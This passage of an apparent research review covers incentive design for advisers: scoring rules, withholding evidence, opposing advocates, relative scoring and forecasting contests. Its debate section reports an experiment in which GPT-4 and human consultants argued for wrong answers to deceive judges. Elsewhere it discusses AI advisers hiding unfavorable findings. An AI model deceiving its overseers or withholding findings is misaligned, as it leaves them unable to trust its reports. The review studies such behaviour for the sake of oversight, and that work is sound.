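Rewarding a single adviser for recommending the decision that turns out to be right works badly in the drug example. An adviser that knows nothing recommends "keep" and is right half the time, because "keep" is right if the benefit and the harm both exist or if neither does. "Expand" is right only if the benefit exists and the harm doesn't, and "restrict" only if the harm exists and the benefit doesn't.

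Now suppose it searches for the benefit and finds a proof. "Expand" is right only if there is no hidden harm, which has probability 1/2. If the search fails, "keep" is still the best recommendation, and it is still right with probability 1/2. So the first search gains the adviser nothing. Two searches do help:

| What the adviser finds | Probability | Best recommendation | Chance that it is right |
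|---|---|---|---|
| One proof | 6/16 | Expand or restrict | 2/3 |
| Both proofs | 1/16 | Keep | 1 |
| No proof | 9/16 | Keep | 5/9 |

Together these give a 5/8 chance of being right. Two searches therefore add 1/8, and since they cost 2, the stake must be at least 16. Below that, the adviser doesn't search at all.

Scoring each fact separately solves the problem. With a two-sided bet on the benefit and another on the harm, every search adds 1/4 of a stake of 4, which equals the cost of the search, whatever the adviser has found about the other fact. A second proof no longer cancels the first, because a proof of the harm raises the score on the harm and doesn't change the score on the benefit. One adviser will investigate both sides, so the regulator doesn't need to hire advocates. The regulator's decision doesn't enter the score, so the adviser's pay is the same whether the regulator is attentive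 or easily persuaded.

Zermeño Vallés (2012), in *Essays on the Principal-Expert Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion about experts whose advice determines a decision. He compares contracts that pay by one fixed formula with contracts that let the expert choose among several formulas after doing the research. Under a single formula, the expert's pay can depend on the findings only if the decision changes, which weakens the motive to search and often makes it worthwhile to distort the decision. With a choice of formulas, pay can depend on the findings even when the decision stays the same.

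In one of his examples, a gambler hires an expert on a basketball game between the Celtics and the Lakers. The best contract lets the expert choose between a payment if the Celtics win and a payment if the Lakers win. It typically allows the expert to tell the gambler to back one team while staking its own pay on the other. This makes sense despite the apparent conflict of interest. Suppose the Celtics start with a 70% chance and the expert's research lowers it to 60%. At even odds, the gambler should still back the Celtics. The expert should choose the Lakers, because its bet is about whether the Celtics' chance is above or below 70%.

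Scoring the facts has two drawbacks. First, an adviser can win each bet half the time by guessing, so the regulator pays an average of 3 per fact for 1 of effort, which leaves the adviser a rent of 2 per fact. Advocates paid only for a win receive no rent. Second, someone must eventually establish both facts, whatever the regulator decides.

### Several facts at once

Many tasks involve a long list of facts, and scoring them separately is not always best. The best choice depends on whether one piece of work informs the adviser about the whole list or each fact needs its own search.

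Li and colleagues study a single task, such as reading a student's essay to mark it on n criteria. The natural method is to score the reader's prediction for each criterion and average the scores. They propose letting the reader choose one criterion after reading the essay, and scoring only that prediction. This achieves at least 1/8 of the largest possible gain, while averaging can do worse by a factor that grows in proportion to n.

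Suppose there are ten criteria, each met with probability 1/2, and reading the essay reveals whether each is met with probability 1/10. Under an average of ten two-sided bets, reading adds only 0.05, because the student still guesses on most criteria. If the student can choose the criterion, reading helps whenever it reveals at least one answer, which happens 65% of the time. Reading then adds 0.33 on average, and the required stake falls from 20 times the cost of reading to about 3 times. When students meet some criteria more often than others, the rule pays most for a surprising report, so it rewards a grader for spotting unusual mistakes.

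The same rule would be a poor choice for the drug regulator, because the benefit and the harm need separate searches. An adviser who can choose which fact to bet on wins with probability 3/4 after one search and 13/16 after two. The second search adds only 1/16, because the adviser could usually bet on the fact it had already investigated, so the stake would have to be 16.

*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) studies this case, in which each task takes its own amount of effort. It shows that finding the best combination of tasks and payments is computationally hard, but that one of two simple rules always comes within a constant factor of the best. One rule adds up separate scores and caps the total. The other pays the full amount if the adviser's reports pass a threshold and nothing if they don't. The capped sum suits cases where the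 adviser succeeds on many tasks and the total is predictable, and the threshold suits the rest. The result also holds if the adviser works through the tasks in sequence and decides along the way whether to continue.

Even with the drug's two facts, an all-or-nothing payment, where the adviser wins S only if it is right about both, improves on separate bets. The adviser's chance of winning is 1/4 with no search, 3/8 with one and 9/16 with two. Two searches are worth their cost of 2 if S is at least 6.4, compared with a total of 8 for two separate bets. The expected payment falls from 6 to 3.6, because guessing both facts correctly is harder than guessing one. At this stake, an adviser who searches for one fact before deciding whether to search for the other will still do the second search, whether or not the first succeeded.

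### Learning over time

Searches often happen one after another, and failed ones change the belief that the next one starts from. In the drug example, the probability that a fact is true falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after one failure and to 1/5 after two. The stake that makes the next search worthwhile changes as well:

| Search | Chance of finding a proof | Stake needed, two-sided bet | Stake needed, quadratic score |
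|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/4 | 4 | 12 |
| Second | 1/6 | 6 | 11.25 |
| Third | 1/10 | 10 | 14.06 |

The bet is still cheaper, but its advantage shrinks from a factor of three to 1.4. A decision-maker who wants a persistent search therefore pays less extra for the quadratic score, and in return learns the adviser's exact belief.

Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, show that raising the reward as the search drags on backfires when nobody else can see the adviser working or finding anything. An adviser who expects the reward to rise can sit idle, wait for the larger payment and then pretend to have made a discovery. The contracts that induce the most work therefore never increase the reward for an adviser who reports nothing.

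Li and Libgober then ask when a single score on a final report does as well as any scheme that also takes the timing of reports into account. It does so in three situations:

- The adviser's belief stays the same as long as it finds nothing.
- Any discovery settles the question completely.
- Discoveries can push the belief in only one direction.

The drug example meets the last two conditions, because a proof is conclusive and can only show that the fact is true. In theory, then, a developer who scores only a model's final answer loses nothing on tasks like searching for a decisive bug or counterexample.

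The timing of reports can matter when discoveries are inconclusive and can point either way. Suppose an analyst examines a company's accounts before a takeover. Finding nothing is mildly reassuring, a suspicious entry is worrying but not decisive, and some documents are direct evidence that the company is sound. As the analyst grows more confident in the company, the reward that first kept them working may tempt them to stop and report good news. A reward suited to their later belief would have been too weak at the start. Li and Libgober find cases where payments that depend on the date of each report make the adviser work more, though never when there are only two periods.

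Even where one final score is enough, the best rule may differ from the two-sided bet. The rule has to keep the adviser working at every belief the adviser passes through, so its sharpest point may not be at the prior. It may also need a middle option that pays something even when the prediction is wrong.

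## Which payment leads advisers to withhold unfavorable facts?

Verdict pay gives an adviser a reason to hide facts that hurt its side, and accuracy pay mostly removes that reason. Suppose an adviser that wins if the regulator expands the drug's use finds proof of the hidden harm. If it reports the proof under verdict pay, it loses its reward. Under accuracy pay, it benefits from the discovery because the proof lets it state the right probability with certainty.

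In the drug example so far, each advocate looked only for the fact that helped its own side. Now suppose that the benefit adviser is the drug's manufacturer, has already proved the benefit, and is the only one who can search the safety records. If it searches honestly for proof of harm and finds none, the probability of harm falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If it would hide proof of harm, it reports nothing regardless of what the records contain, so its silence carries no information and the probability stays at 1/2.

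Suppose a mistaken expansion causes a loss of 1.5 and a mistaken failure to expand causes a loss of 1. If the probability that expansion is a mistake is 1/3, the average loss is 0.5 from expanding and 0.67 from keeping the current use, so the regulator should expand. If the probability is 1/2, the average loss is 0.75 from expanding and 0.5 from keeping the current use, so it should not.

| | Regulator's decision | Average cost |
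|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer reports any proof of harm | Expand unless there is proof | 0.375 |
| Manufacturer hides proof, and the regulator knows it would | Keep | 0.5 |
| Manufacturer hides proof, and the regulator takes silence at face value | Expand | 0.75 |

If nobody searched for the harm, the loss would also be 0.5. A trusting regulator therefore does worse with this adviser than if nobody looked at the safety records.

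### Reading silence as bad news

One safeguard is a skeptical decision-maker who assumes the worst when an adviser says nothing. Suppose everyone knows that a drug manufacturer has finished a trial that rates its drug's safety from 1 to 10. A manufacturer with a 10 will publish it. Silence then means 9 at best, so a manufacturer with a 9 publishes too, and so on down the scale until only a manufacturer with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this *unraveling*. Che and Severinov (2017) explain in *Disclosure and Legal Advice* that it depends on everyone knowing that the adviser has the evidence. A judge who isn't sure of that can't tell whether a silent adviser is hiding evidence or has none, so some unfavorable evidence stays hidden.

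Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give a formula for what silence should mean. Let π be the prior belief, p the probability that the adviser has evidence, F the probability that this evidence is bad enough to hide, and m the average belief that the hidden evidence would justify. After silence, the decision-maker should believe

[(1 − p)π + pFm]/(1 − p + pF).

This is an average of the prior, which applies if the adviser has nothing to report, and m, which applies if it is hiding something. If neither reporting nor hiding costs anything, the adviser reports whatever looks better than silence.

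Suppose the manufacturer may have a study that puts the probability that the drug is safe anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If there is a 50% chance that it has a study, it hides any result below 0.41. The cutoff falls to 0.24 if the chance is 90%, and to 0.09 if it is 99%. The manufacturer still hides some results when it almost certainly has a study, but it gains little by doing so, because the regulator then responds to silence by putting the probability of safety at only 0.09.

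Skepticism helps less in the original drug example. A search there can prove the harm but not its absence, so the manufacturer never has good news to report and always stays silent. A skeptical regulator avoids the loss of 0.75 but still incurs a loss of 0.5, because it cannot work out what the manufacturer knows.

Announcing a harsher rule in advance may not help either. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) study a single agent who gathers evidence for a decision-maker in *Mechanism Design for Acquisition of/Stochastic Evidence*. They find that when the only choices are to accept or reject, the decision-maker does no better with the best binding rule than in the best equilibrium without one.

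Che and Severinov add that an adviser may even gain by hiding *favorable* evidence. A lawyer can leave out favorable facts when the client would win without them, and so build a reputation for omitting redundant evidence. The judge is then less likely to attribute the lawyer's silence to bad news, which helps the lawyer in other cases where there is something unfavorable to hide.

### An opponent who reports what the other side hides

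The other classic safeguard is to hear several advisers with conflicting interests, which can help even a decision-maker who doesn't interpret silence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), whose argument Beniers and colleagues summarize, distinguish a sophisticated decision-maker, who understands the advisers' motives, from an unsophisticated one, who learns only what someone reports. The unsophisticated one benefits from the conflict because a fact that one adviser wants to hide is often one that another wants to report.

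This works best when both advisers have the same evidence. Che and Severinov's model also covers cases in which only one party has the evidence or neither does. If both parties have it, the one it helps will disclose it, but a party that alone has the evidence will disclose it only if it helps their own case.

Suppose the harm adviser gets its own access to the safety records and, as before, proves a real harm half the time. If it reports nothing, the probability of harm falls to 1/3. The average cost returns to 0.375, so the harm adviser has undone the damage from the manufacturer's silence. But the manufacturer's search is still wasted, since two failed searches, both reported honestly, would have lowered the probability to 1/5.

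When one side has better access to evidence, a decision-maker can learn something from the silence of both. Suppose a regulator thinks a drug is equally likely to be harmful or safe. The manufacturer has a conclusive study with probability 0.9, its critic has one with probability 0.5, and each reports its study only if the result helps its case. If the drug is harmful, the manufacturer is always silent and the critic is silent half the time. If the drug is safe, the critic is always silent and the manufacturer is silent one time in ten. Silence from both is therefore five times as likely if the drug is harmful, and it raises the probability of harm from 1/2 to 5/6. The regulator should therefore put the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

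This kind of inference is central to *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin 1997), which compares hearing two opposed parties with letting an arbitrator investigate. Shin finds that hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. The version published in 1998 attributes this advantage to the arbitrator's ability to allocate the burden of proof effectively.

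People do not seem to reason this way. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, tested Shin's prediction in cases where the proceedings had not revealed the decisive facts, and their decision-makers did not make the inferences Shin describes. Those in the adversarial procedure were also more likely to divide the amount at stake equally than those in the inquisitorial one. In the drug example, a decision-maker who treated the two silences alike would leave the probability of harm at 1/2 instead of raising it to 5/6, so the manufacturer would benefit from having hidden its study.

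Even when neither side stays silent, unequal access to evidence can distort what a decision-maker hears. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a judge who relies on the most favorable evidence from each side with a neutral investigator who averages a sample. Neither method is always better. Suppose pieces of evidence are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the truth is the midpoint, 0.5. If each side looks at nine pieces and shows its best, the judge sees about 0.9 and 0.1, whose midpoint is 0.5. But if the side favoring low values looks at only one piece, the judge sees about 0.9 and 0.5, and the midpoint is about 0.7.

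### What happened when experts hid passages from judges

Michael and colleagues tested the value of an opponent under favorable conditions, because both debaters could read the whole story. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations. A consultant, who had no opponent, got twice as much space.

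| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge chose the correct answer | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story revealed | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

The difference in accuracy was narrowly significant (p = 0.04). Judges learned more in debates despite seeing less of the story. Judges in consultancies would have scored better by declaring 50% at the start and stopping, which earns −1.

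Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues examined the judges' mistakes and found that in 52% of those made in consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent can supply that evidence, but in 46% of the mistakes made in debates, the honest debater had not used important evidence when it was needed. These percentages are rough because each condition had only about 25 mistakes.

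The advantage of debate disappeared when GPT-4, a language model from 2023, replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less than people did and often repeated itself. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, and judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% when it argued for the correct one. Michael and colleagues expect debate to matter more as models become better at deception, because a skilled consultant is more dangerous without an opponent.

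The experiment supports adding an opponent when advisers are paid by the verdict, but it doesn't compare that payment with paying for accuracy. Consultants and debaters both earned their scores by convincing the judge. A consultant paid for giving the judge the correct answer would have had no reason to hide the decisive passage. The comparison between debates and consultancies was also not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added the consultancies partway through and the group of participants changed over time.

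### Searching more and hiding more

Dewatripont and Tirole propose another way to limit withholding, by dividing the work so that no adviser finds anything they would want to hide. A single adviser paid for changing the decision would discard one of two conflicting proofs. Two advocates each find only proof that helps their own case, so both proofs reach the regulator. Beniers and colleagues, whose advocates work the same way, observe that because searching takes effort, advisers look only for information they want to supply.

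This no longer holds if looking for one fact can turn up the other. An AI adviser that reads a long document looking for the benefit will also read the pages about the harm. Palumbo, in *Optimal Duplication of Effort in Advocacy Systems*, builds on Dewatripont and Tirole and finds that advocates can then usefully monitor each other. Such monitoring leaves less room for manipulation, and in Palumbo's model it works better than penalizing detected manipulation.

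Disagreement with the decision-maker can by itself encourage an adviser both to search for evidence and to hide it. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser who has the same goal as the decision-maker but a different opinion about the facts. Suppose both are estimating the size of a drug's effect. The decision-maker's best guess is 0 and the adviser's is 1, each with a variance of 1. The adviser may obtain a study that measures the effect with an error variance of 1. After seeing the study, each moves their estimate halfway toward its result, so their disagreement shrinks from 1 to 1/2.

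If everyone sees the study, an adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker gains 1/2 from the reduced uncertainty and another 1² − (1/2)² = 3/4 from bringing the decision-maker closer to the adviser's view. An adviser who already agreed would gain only the 1/2, so the one who disagrees has 2.5 times as much to gain from a study.

Now suppose the adviser can hide the study, and the decision-maker expects the adviser to have a study half the time. In equilibrium, the adviser withholds results between about −2.29 and −0.29, and the decision-maker lowers the estimate from 0 to about −0.15 when the adviser is silent. The prospect of this reaction adds at least 0.31 to the value of having a study to show. Che and Kartik call this motive "avoiding prejudice." The adviser still discloses results below −2.29, because after seeing them even the adviser thinks an estimate of −0.15 would be too high.

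Che and Kartik conclude that a decision-maker who can choose an adviser should pick one whose opinion differs at least slightly from their own. A small disagreement leads the adviser to hide very little but make noticeably more effort.

Verdict pay creates a different kind of disagreement, one of preferences rather than opinions. An adviser rewarded for expansion wants the regulator to expand whatever the facts are, but needn't believe that they favor it. Che and Kartik show that a bias creates the same incentive to hide findings whether it comes from preferences or opinions, but that the incentive to search depends on the source. If findings are public, a bias in preferences alone doesn't increase the incentive to search, because the adviser has no reason to expect the evidence to move the decision-maker its way. Che and Kartik's finding that disagreement is worth having therefore applies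 only partly to verdict pay, although a prize for changing the decision, which their model leaves out, can still motivate a search.

Forcing an adviser to reveal everything may seem like an obvious solution, but it can remove the reason to search. Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, consider a sender whose payoff depends on what the decision-maker believes. Suppose the manufacturer's reward is proportional to the regulator's probability that the drug is harmless, which starts at 1/2. A search proves the harm one time in four, which lowers this probability to 0, and otherwise raises it to 2/3. The average is

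(1/4)(0) + (3/4)(2/3) = 1/2,

so a manufacturer who must report everything gains nothing by searching. If it can hide evidence at some cost, Xu and Suen find that it searches more when hiding is cheaper. More searching makes silence more suspicious, which in turn discourages hiding. Greater freedom to conceal can therefore lead to more disclosure overall.

### When a second adviser makes things worse

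An opponent can expose what an adviser hides, but may also give the adviser less reason to search for evidence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, show this for experts whose payoffs are proportional to the decision-maker's belief and who obtain separate pieces of evidence.

Suppose the manufacturer's reward is again proportional to the regulator's probability that the drug is harmless. A search now produces a conclusive study half the time, whether the drug is harmful or not. Half of these studies are favorable, so a search gives the manufacturer something worth reporting one time in four. If the regulator hears nothing, its probability that the drug is harmless falls to 1/3. If it sees a favorable study, that probability rises to 1, which is 2/3 higher than after silence, so a search adds 1/6 of the stake on average.

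If a critic searches in the same way and both sides report nothing, their silences cancel out and the regulator's estimate stays at 1/2. A favorable study then gains the manufacturer only 1/2 of the stake, and a search adds 1/8 of the stake on average. If a search costs 1, the smallest stake that makes searching worthwhile rises from 6 to 8. If the second adviser is on the manufacturer's side instead, that minimum rises to 10.

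The critic's silence reassures the regulator, so the manufacturer has less to lose by having no evidence. Kartik and colleagues conclude that a decision-maker may do better with one well-informed expert than with several who have each searched less, even if the experts are opposed. They note that Dewatripont and Tirole, by contrast, let the decision-maker commit to payments based on the outcome. A decision-maker who designs the payments can raise the stake to make up for the experts' weaker motive to search.

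A second adviser may also change how much the first one hides. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, this depends on which is more expensive, reporting or hiding:

- If neither costs anything, each adviser hides exactly what it would hide alone.
- If hiding is costly, each adviser reports more when another is present. One such cost is a fine. In January 2015, US regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.
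- If reporting is costly, each adviser reports less, and the decision-maker can end up worse off with two opposed advisers than with one.

An adviser with a fairly bad study may be unsure whether to hide it. If hiding risks a fine, the adviser will consider it only if silence would leave the regulator with a better opinion of the drug than the study justifies. The adviser expects another informed adviser to correct that opinion on average, which makes hiding less attractive. If reporting is expensive instead, the adviser who is unsure has a study somewhat better than the regulator would assume from silence. This adviser expects the other one to correct the regulator's opinion in its favor, so it stays silent and saves the expense.

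Penalizing long answers makes it less rewarding for an AI adviser to report facts, while penalizing omissions found in an audit makes it less rewarding to hide them. If the theory carries over to AI advisers, adding an opponent would reduce withholding under the audit and increase it under the length penalty. These results assume that the adviser's reward is proportional to the decision-maker's belief, so they don't apply directly to debates where the winner gets the whole reward.

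Letting advisers question each other about hidden evidence may backfire too. In Fluet and Lanzi's *Cross-Examination* (2021), two opposed parties gather information and decide what to disclose, and each can then try to convince the decision-maker that the other is withholding something. Fluet and Lanzi find that this makes decisions worse, partly because both parties become less likely to gather information.

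### What accuracy pay leaves out

An adviser paid for accuracy loses money by leaving a finding out of its own forecast. Suppose an adviser with a quadratic score finds proof of the harm. It earns the full stake if it reports a probability of 1, but only 5/9 of the stake if it reports 1/3, as if the search had failed. Hiding the proof therefore costs it 4/9 of the stake, or the whole stake under the two-sided bet. This holds whichever side the proof favors, even without a skeptical regulator or an opponent. Relative scoring is an exception because it pays each adviser its own score minus the other's, which gives each a reason to keep its rival ignorant.

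However, the score depends on the probability the adviser reports and not on the evidence behind it. An adviser that reports a probability of 1 earns the full stake whether or not it hands over the proof. It has no reason to hide the proof from the regulator, but if writing up the evidence takes effort, an accurate adviser may give no explanation at all.

This may not matter if the regulator has one adviser and needs only one probability, but it matters more when the regulator has to combine reports. Suppose two advisers each search the safety records, find nothing and honestly report that the probability of harm is 1/3. If their searches were independent, the combined probability is 1/5. If they ran the same search on the same records, it is still 1/3. The reports are identical in both cases, so the regulator needs to know what each adviser did. If wrongly expanding the use of a drug with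 a proven benefit is three times as bad as wrongly failing to expand it, the regulator should expand its use when the probability of harm is 1/5 but not when it is 1/3.

An adviser paid for accuracy also has no reason to report facts that don't affect its score. If the regulator pays for an accurate forecast of a drug's heart damage, the adviser earns nothing by mentioning evidence of liver damage. An advocate who gains when the regulator restricts the drug would report that evidence.

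## Do advisers' interests stay opposed when both are paid for accuracy?

Paying both advisers for accuracy usually ends the conflict between them. If the decision-maker scores each adviser separately against the truth, their rewards tend to rise and fall together, and neither earns anything by showing that the other is wrong. The decision-maker can restore the conflict by rewarding each adviser for being more accurate than the other, but this gives each a reason to keep the other ignorant.

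### How opposed two rewards are

*Game Harmony* (Zizzo, 2000) measures how far two players' interests agree by the correlation between their payoffs. The correlation is −1 if one player's gain always comes with a matching loss for the other, 0 if the payoffs are unrelated, and 1 if they rise and fall together. Players with constant-sum rewards therefore have fully opposed interests. Zizzo's *On the Measurement of Harmony in Normal Form Games* places most games between the extremes and reviews evidence that people cooperate more when their interests agree more.

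Zizzo compares payoffs across all the outcomes of a game. In the drug example it makes more sense to weight each outcome by its probability when both advisers search. Suppose that both look for the hidden harm, keep their findings to themselves, and face a two-sided bet on whether the harm exists. If the drug is harmless, neither finds a proof and both win by betting on "no harm". If the harm exists, each wins only if its own search succeeds, which happens half the time. Each adviser wins with probability 3/4, and both win with probability 5/8, so the correlation is 1/3. The same calculation for other payments gives:

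| Payment | Correlation between the two rewards |
|---|---|
| Verdict pay, constant-sum | −1 |
| Verdict pay for a win only | −0.23 |
| Accuracy pay, each adviser scored on a different fact | 0 |
| Accuracy pay on the same fact, findings private | 0.33 |
| Accuracy pay on the same fact, findings shared | 1 |

Under a constant-sum reward, the advisers can't both gain by agreeing on what to report, because the total is fixed. Under verdict pay for a win only, they can. If both find proof, the regulator keeps the drug's use as it is and neither earns anything. By tossing a coin to decide who hides its proof, they would raise each adviser's expected pay from 1 to 1.17. Even the constant-sum reward leaves room for a pact to do no work. With a stake of 8, each adviser expects 4 whether both search or neither does, so both save the cost of 1 by staying idle. (At any higher stake, each would gain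 by secretly breaking the pact.)

Two advisers scored separately for accuracy gain nothing by agreeing on a false report, because both scores depend on the truth. Pooling their evidence helps them and the regulator, but it also tempts each adviser to leave the searching to the other.

### Free-riding and copying

If the advisers pool their findings on the harm before they report, one search gives each a 3/4 chance of winning the bet. Two searches miss a real harm only one time in four, which raises the chance to 7/8. The second search therefore adds 1/8 of the stake to each adviser's expected winnings, half as much as the first, and is worth its cost only if the stake is at least 8, compared with 4 for the first.

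At a stake of 6, each adviser expects 4.25 after costs if both search. If only one searches, the searcher expects 3.5 and the other expects 4.5. If neither searches, each expects 3. Each adviser therefore does better when at least one of them searches, but does best when only the other does. If they can't coordinate, then in the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each searches two times out of three, and neither searches one time in nine.

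This problem is much smaller with the quadratic score, where the stake that makes a second search worthwhile rises only from 12 to 15. Unlike the bet, the quadratic score rewards the more precise belief that a second failed search brings.

An adviser that can see the other's report doesn't need to see the evidence. Copying the report of an adviser who has searched wins the bet three times out of four, as often as searching for itself would, and takes no effort. Copying is also safe, because the copier does badly only when the other adviser does too.

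Mann (2022), in *Optimising Collective Accuracy among Rational Individuals in Sequential Decision-Making with Competition*, works out how copying affects a larger group. Each member chooses between two options after seeing the earlier choices and a private clue that alone would lead to the right option two times out of three. When the only reward is for being right, members increasingly follow those who chose before them. In a group of 25, each member is right more often than it would be alone, but the majority is right less often than if everyone had chosen alone. The group tends to agree almost completely, sometimes on the wrong option.

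Mann's remedy is to cut the reward for an option each time someone picks it. In this example, one earlier choice makes an option twice as likely to be correct, so halving its reward exactly offsets the incentive to copy that choice. Members then rely on their own clues again. The decision-maker needs to know roughly how good the clues are, but Mann finds that a wide range of cuts improves the group's accuracy.

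Separate scores also give an adviser no reason to correct the other. Suppose one adviser misreads a table in the safety records and reports that the drug is probably harmless, and the other notices. The second adviser can use the correct figure in its own report, but earns nothing for telling the regulator about the misreading. Under constant-sum verdict pay with a stake of 8, it would earn 4 more for the same correction if that turned a loss into a draw.

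If both advisers misread the table in the same way, as two copies of one model might, they lose the bet only after the harm emerges. Until then, the regulator sees two matching reports and may take them as confirmation. An opponent paid by the verdict would at least have a reason to recheck the table, although it might repeat the error.

### Subtracting the other adviser's score

*Relative scoring* restores the conflict by paying each adviser its own accuracy score minus the other's. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) extends the idea to any number of forecasters by paying each their own score minus the average of everyone else's. The payments sum to zero, so two advisers' payments again have a correlation of −1. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* (Johnstone, 2007) describes the rule as both proper and self-financing.

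Honesty survives because an adviser controls only half of the formula. If S(r) is the score for reporting r, the first adviser receives

S(r₁) − S(r₂).

The first adviser's choice of r₁ doesn't change the second term, so the report that maximizes its expected score also maximizes the expected difference. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) proves that this holds even if the first adviser thinks the other knows more.

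Honest reporting is no longer the first adviser's best strategy if the second adviser sees the first report and reacts to it. Suppose the first adviser has proof of the harm, and the second starts with an estimate of 1/2 and moves halfway toward whatever the first reports. Under the quadratic score, if the first adviser honestly reports 1, the second reports 0.75 and the first gains 0.0625 of the stake. If the first instead reports 0.83, the second reports 0.67 and the first gains 0.083. The decision-maker should therefore collect both reports at the same time and keep each sealed until both are in.

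When reports are sealed and findings are private, a search is worth as much to each adviser as it was to a single adviser. A stake of 4 on the two-sided bet is again enough, and neither adviser can free-ride because it can't see what the other found or reported. But each adviser now expects a reward of zero and spends 1 on searching, so it would rather not take part. Kilgour and Gerchak allow for a subsidy to solve this. A regulator who can fine advisers needs to add only 1 for each, which leaves them no rent. A regulator who can't must add 4 for each to cover an adviser's largest possible loss. An adviser then receives 8 if it alone is right, 4 if both are right or both wrong, and nothing if only the other is right. These payments are the same as constant-sum verdict pay with a stake of 8, except that they depend on the truth instead of the regulator's decision.

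Advisers stop helping each other when they are paid for their lead over the other. Suppose one adviser has proof of the harm and the other has not searched and is guessing. With a stake of 4, the guesser's expected score is 2. Seeing the proof raises it to 4, so the adviser who shared the proof loses a lead of 2. If the other adviser had searched and failed, it would have bet on "no harm" and scored nothing, so sharing the proof would lose a lead of 4. If each adviser were paid only for its own score, sharing the proof would not reduce its pay.

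Forcing the advisers to pool their findings wouldn't fix this. A shared finding raises both scores equally and leaves the difference at zero, so searching wouldn't be worthwhile however large the stake. Relative scoring motivates the advisers to search only if they keep their findings from each other. The regulator can still learn everything they find by asking each adviser to submit its evidence with its sealed report, but the advisers can't build on each other's work.

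Relative pay is often recommended because it cancels luck that affects both sides, such as an unusually hard question. But subtracting the other score reduces the random variation in an adviser's reward only if the correlation between the scores is above 1/2. In the drug example the correlation is 1/3, and subtraction raises the reward's standard deviation from 1.73 to 2. Two copies of one model probably do badly on the same questions, so subtraction might help more in training, though this is a guess from the formula.

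### Contests with a single prize

Relative scoring pays in proportion to the gap between two scores. Many real competitions instead give the whole prize to whoever scores best, which removes the incentive to report honestly. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters*, show that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 1. Forecasters whose beliefs are well calibrated then look overconfident. A decision-maker who knows that forecasters are exaggerating can correct for it, but one who takes the reports at face value will be overconfident too.

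Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which two forecasters believe that an event has probability 0.8 and 0.9, respectively. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which the first forecaster thinks has probability 0.2. If the first forecaster instead reports anything above 0.9, they win whenever the event happens, which they think has probability 0.8.

Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest for predicting college basketball games on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. He modeled the games and what the other contestants would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. The organizers wanted accurate forecasts, but his entry was optimized for placing in the top five, and some of his effort went into predicting competitors instead of basketball.

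Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can make honesty strictly best. Such a contest has only a few possible results, but a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some changes to a report can't affect who wins. They instead propose a lottery in which each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of the prize. That chance goes up or down by 1/n of the gap between the forecaster's score and the average of the others' scores, so the chances always sum to 1. With the quadratic score, the forecaster who believes 0.8 now expects to win with probability 0.505 by being honest and 0.494 by reporting 0.95.

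The lottery rewards accuracy only weakly. In the drug example with two advisers, a search raises the chance of winning by only 1/24, so the prize would have to be 24 to make searching worthwhile. Yet Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no contest that encourages honest forecasts picks the more accurate of two forecasters more often than the lottery does when there is a single event. If there are many independent events, the organizer can run a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The chance that the best forecaster gets the prize then approaches certainty as the number of events grows.

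Competing for reputation can make an adviser contradict their own evidence. *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2023) models two experts advising a decision-maker who learns the truth only some of the time. Each expert wants to look better informed than the other, and one starts with a stronger reputation. When they disagree and the decision-maker doesn't learn the truth, the stronger expert gets more credit. That expert may therefore disagree on purpose, since this hurts the weaker expert's reputation more than their own. Better evidence can make this worse, because it helps the stronger expert predict what the weaker one will say.

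This happens only if the experts' reputations differ enough and the decision-maker learns the truth too rarely. If each expert cares only about their own reputation, an honest equilibrium always exists. Two equally respected experts behave the same way whether or not they compare themselves with each other, which is somewhat reassuring if the advisers are copies of one model.

### Competition and evidence gathering in the laboratory

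In theory, relative scoring with private findings gives people the same motive to search as separate scores do. In *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024) tested a related kind of competition by asking 400 students at Florida State University to imagine being financial analysts who choose between making many forecasts and making careful ones.

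For each forecast, a student saw 15 face-down cards, each equally likely to be red or green, chose how many to turn over, from 5 to 15, and then said which color was in the majority. The student could turn over 100 cards in each block of the experiment, enough for 7 to 20 forecasts, so making more forecasts meant having less evidence for each. The score was the number of correct forecasts minus the number of wrong ones.

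Under noncompetitive pay, students earned $1.50 per point. Under competitive pay, the best of five students earned $2.50 per point, the worst earned $0.50, and the other three earned $1.50. Some students also learned how many cards the others in their group had turned over on average, what they had scored, or both. Everyone played the first block under noncompetitive pay, and the differences began in the second:

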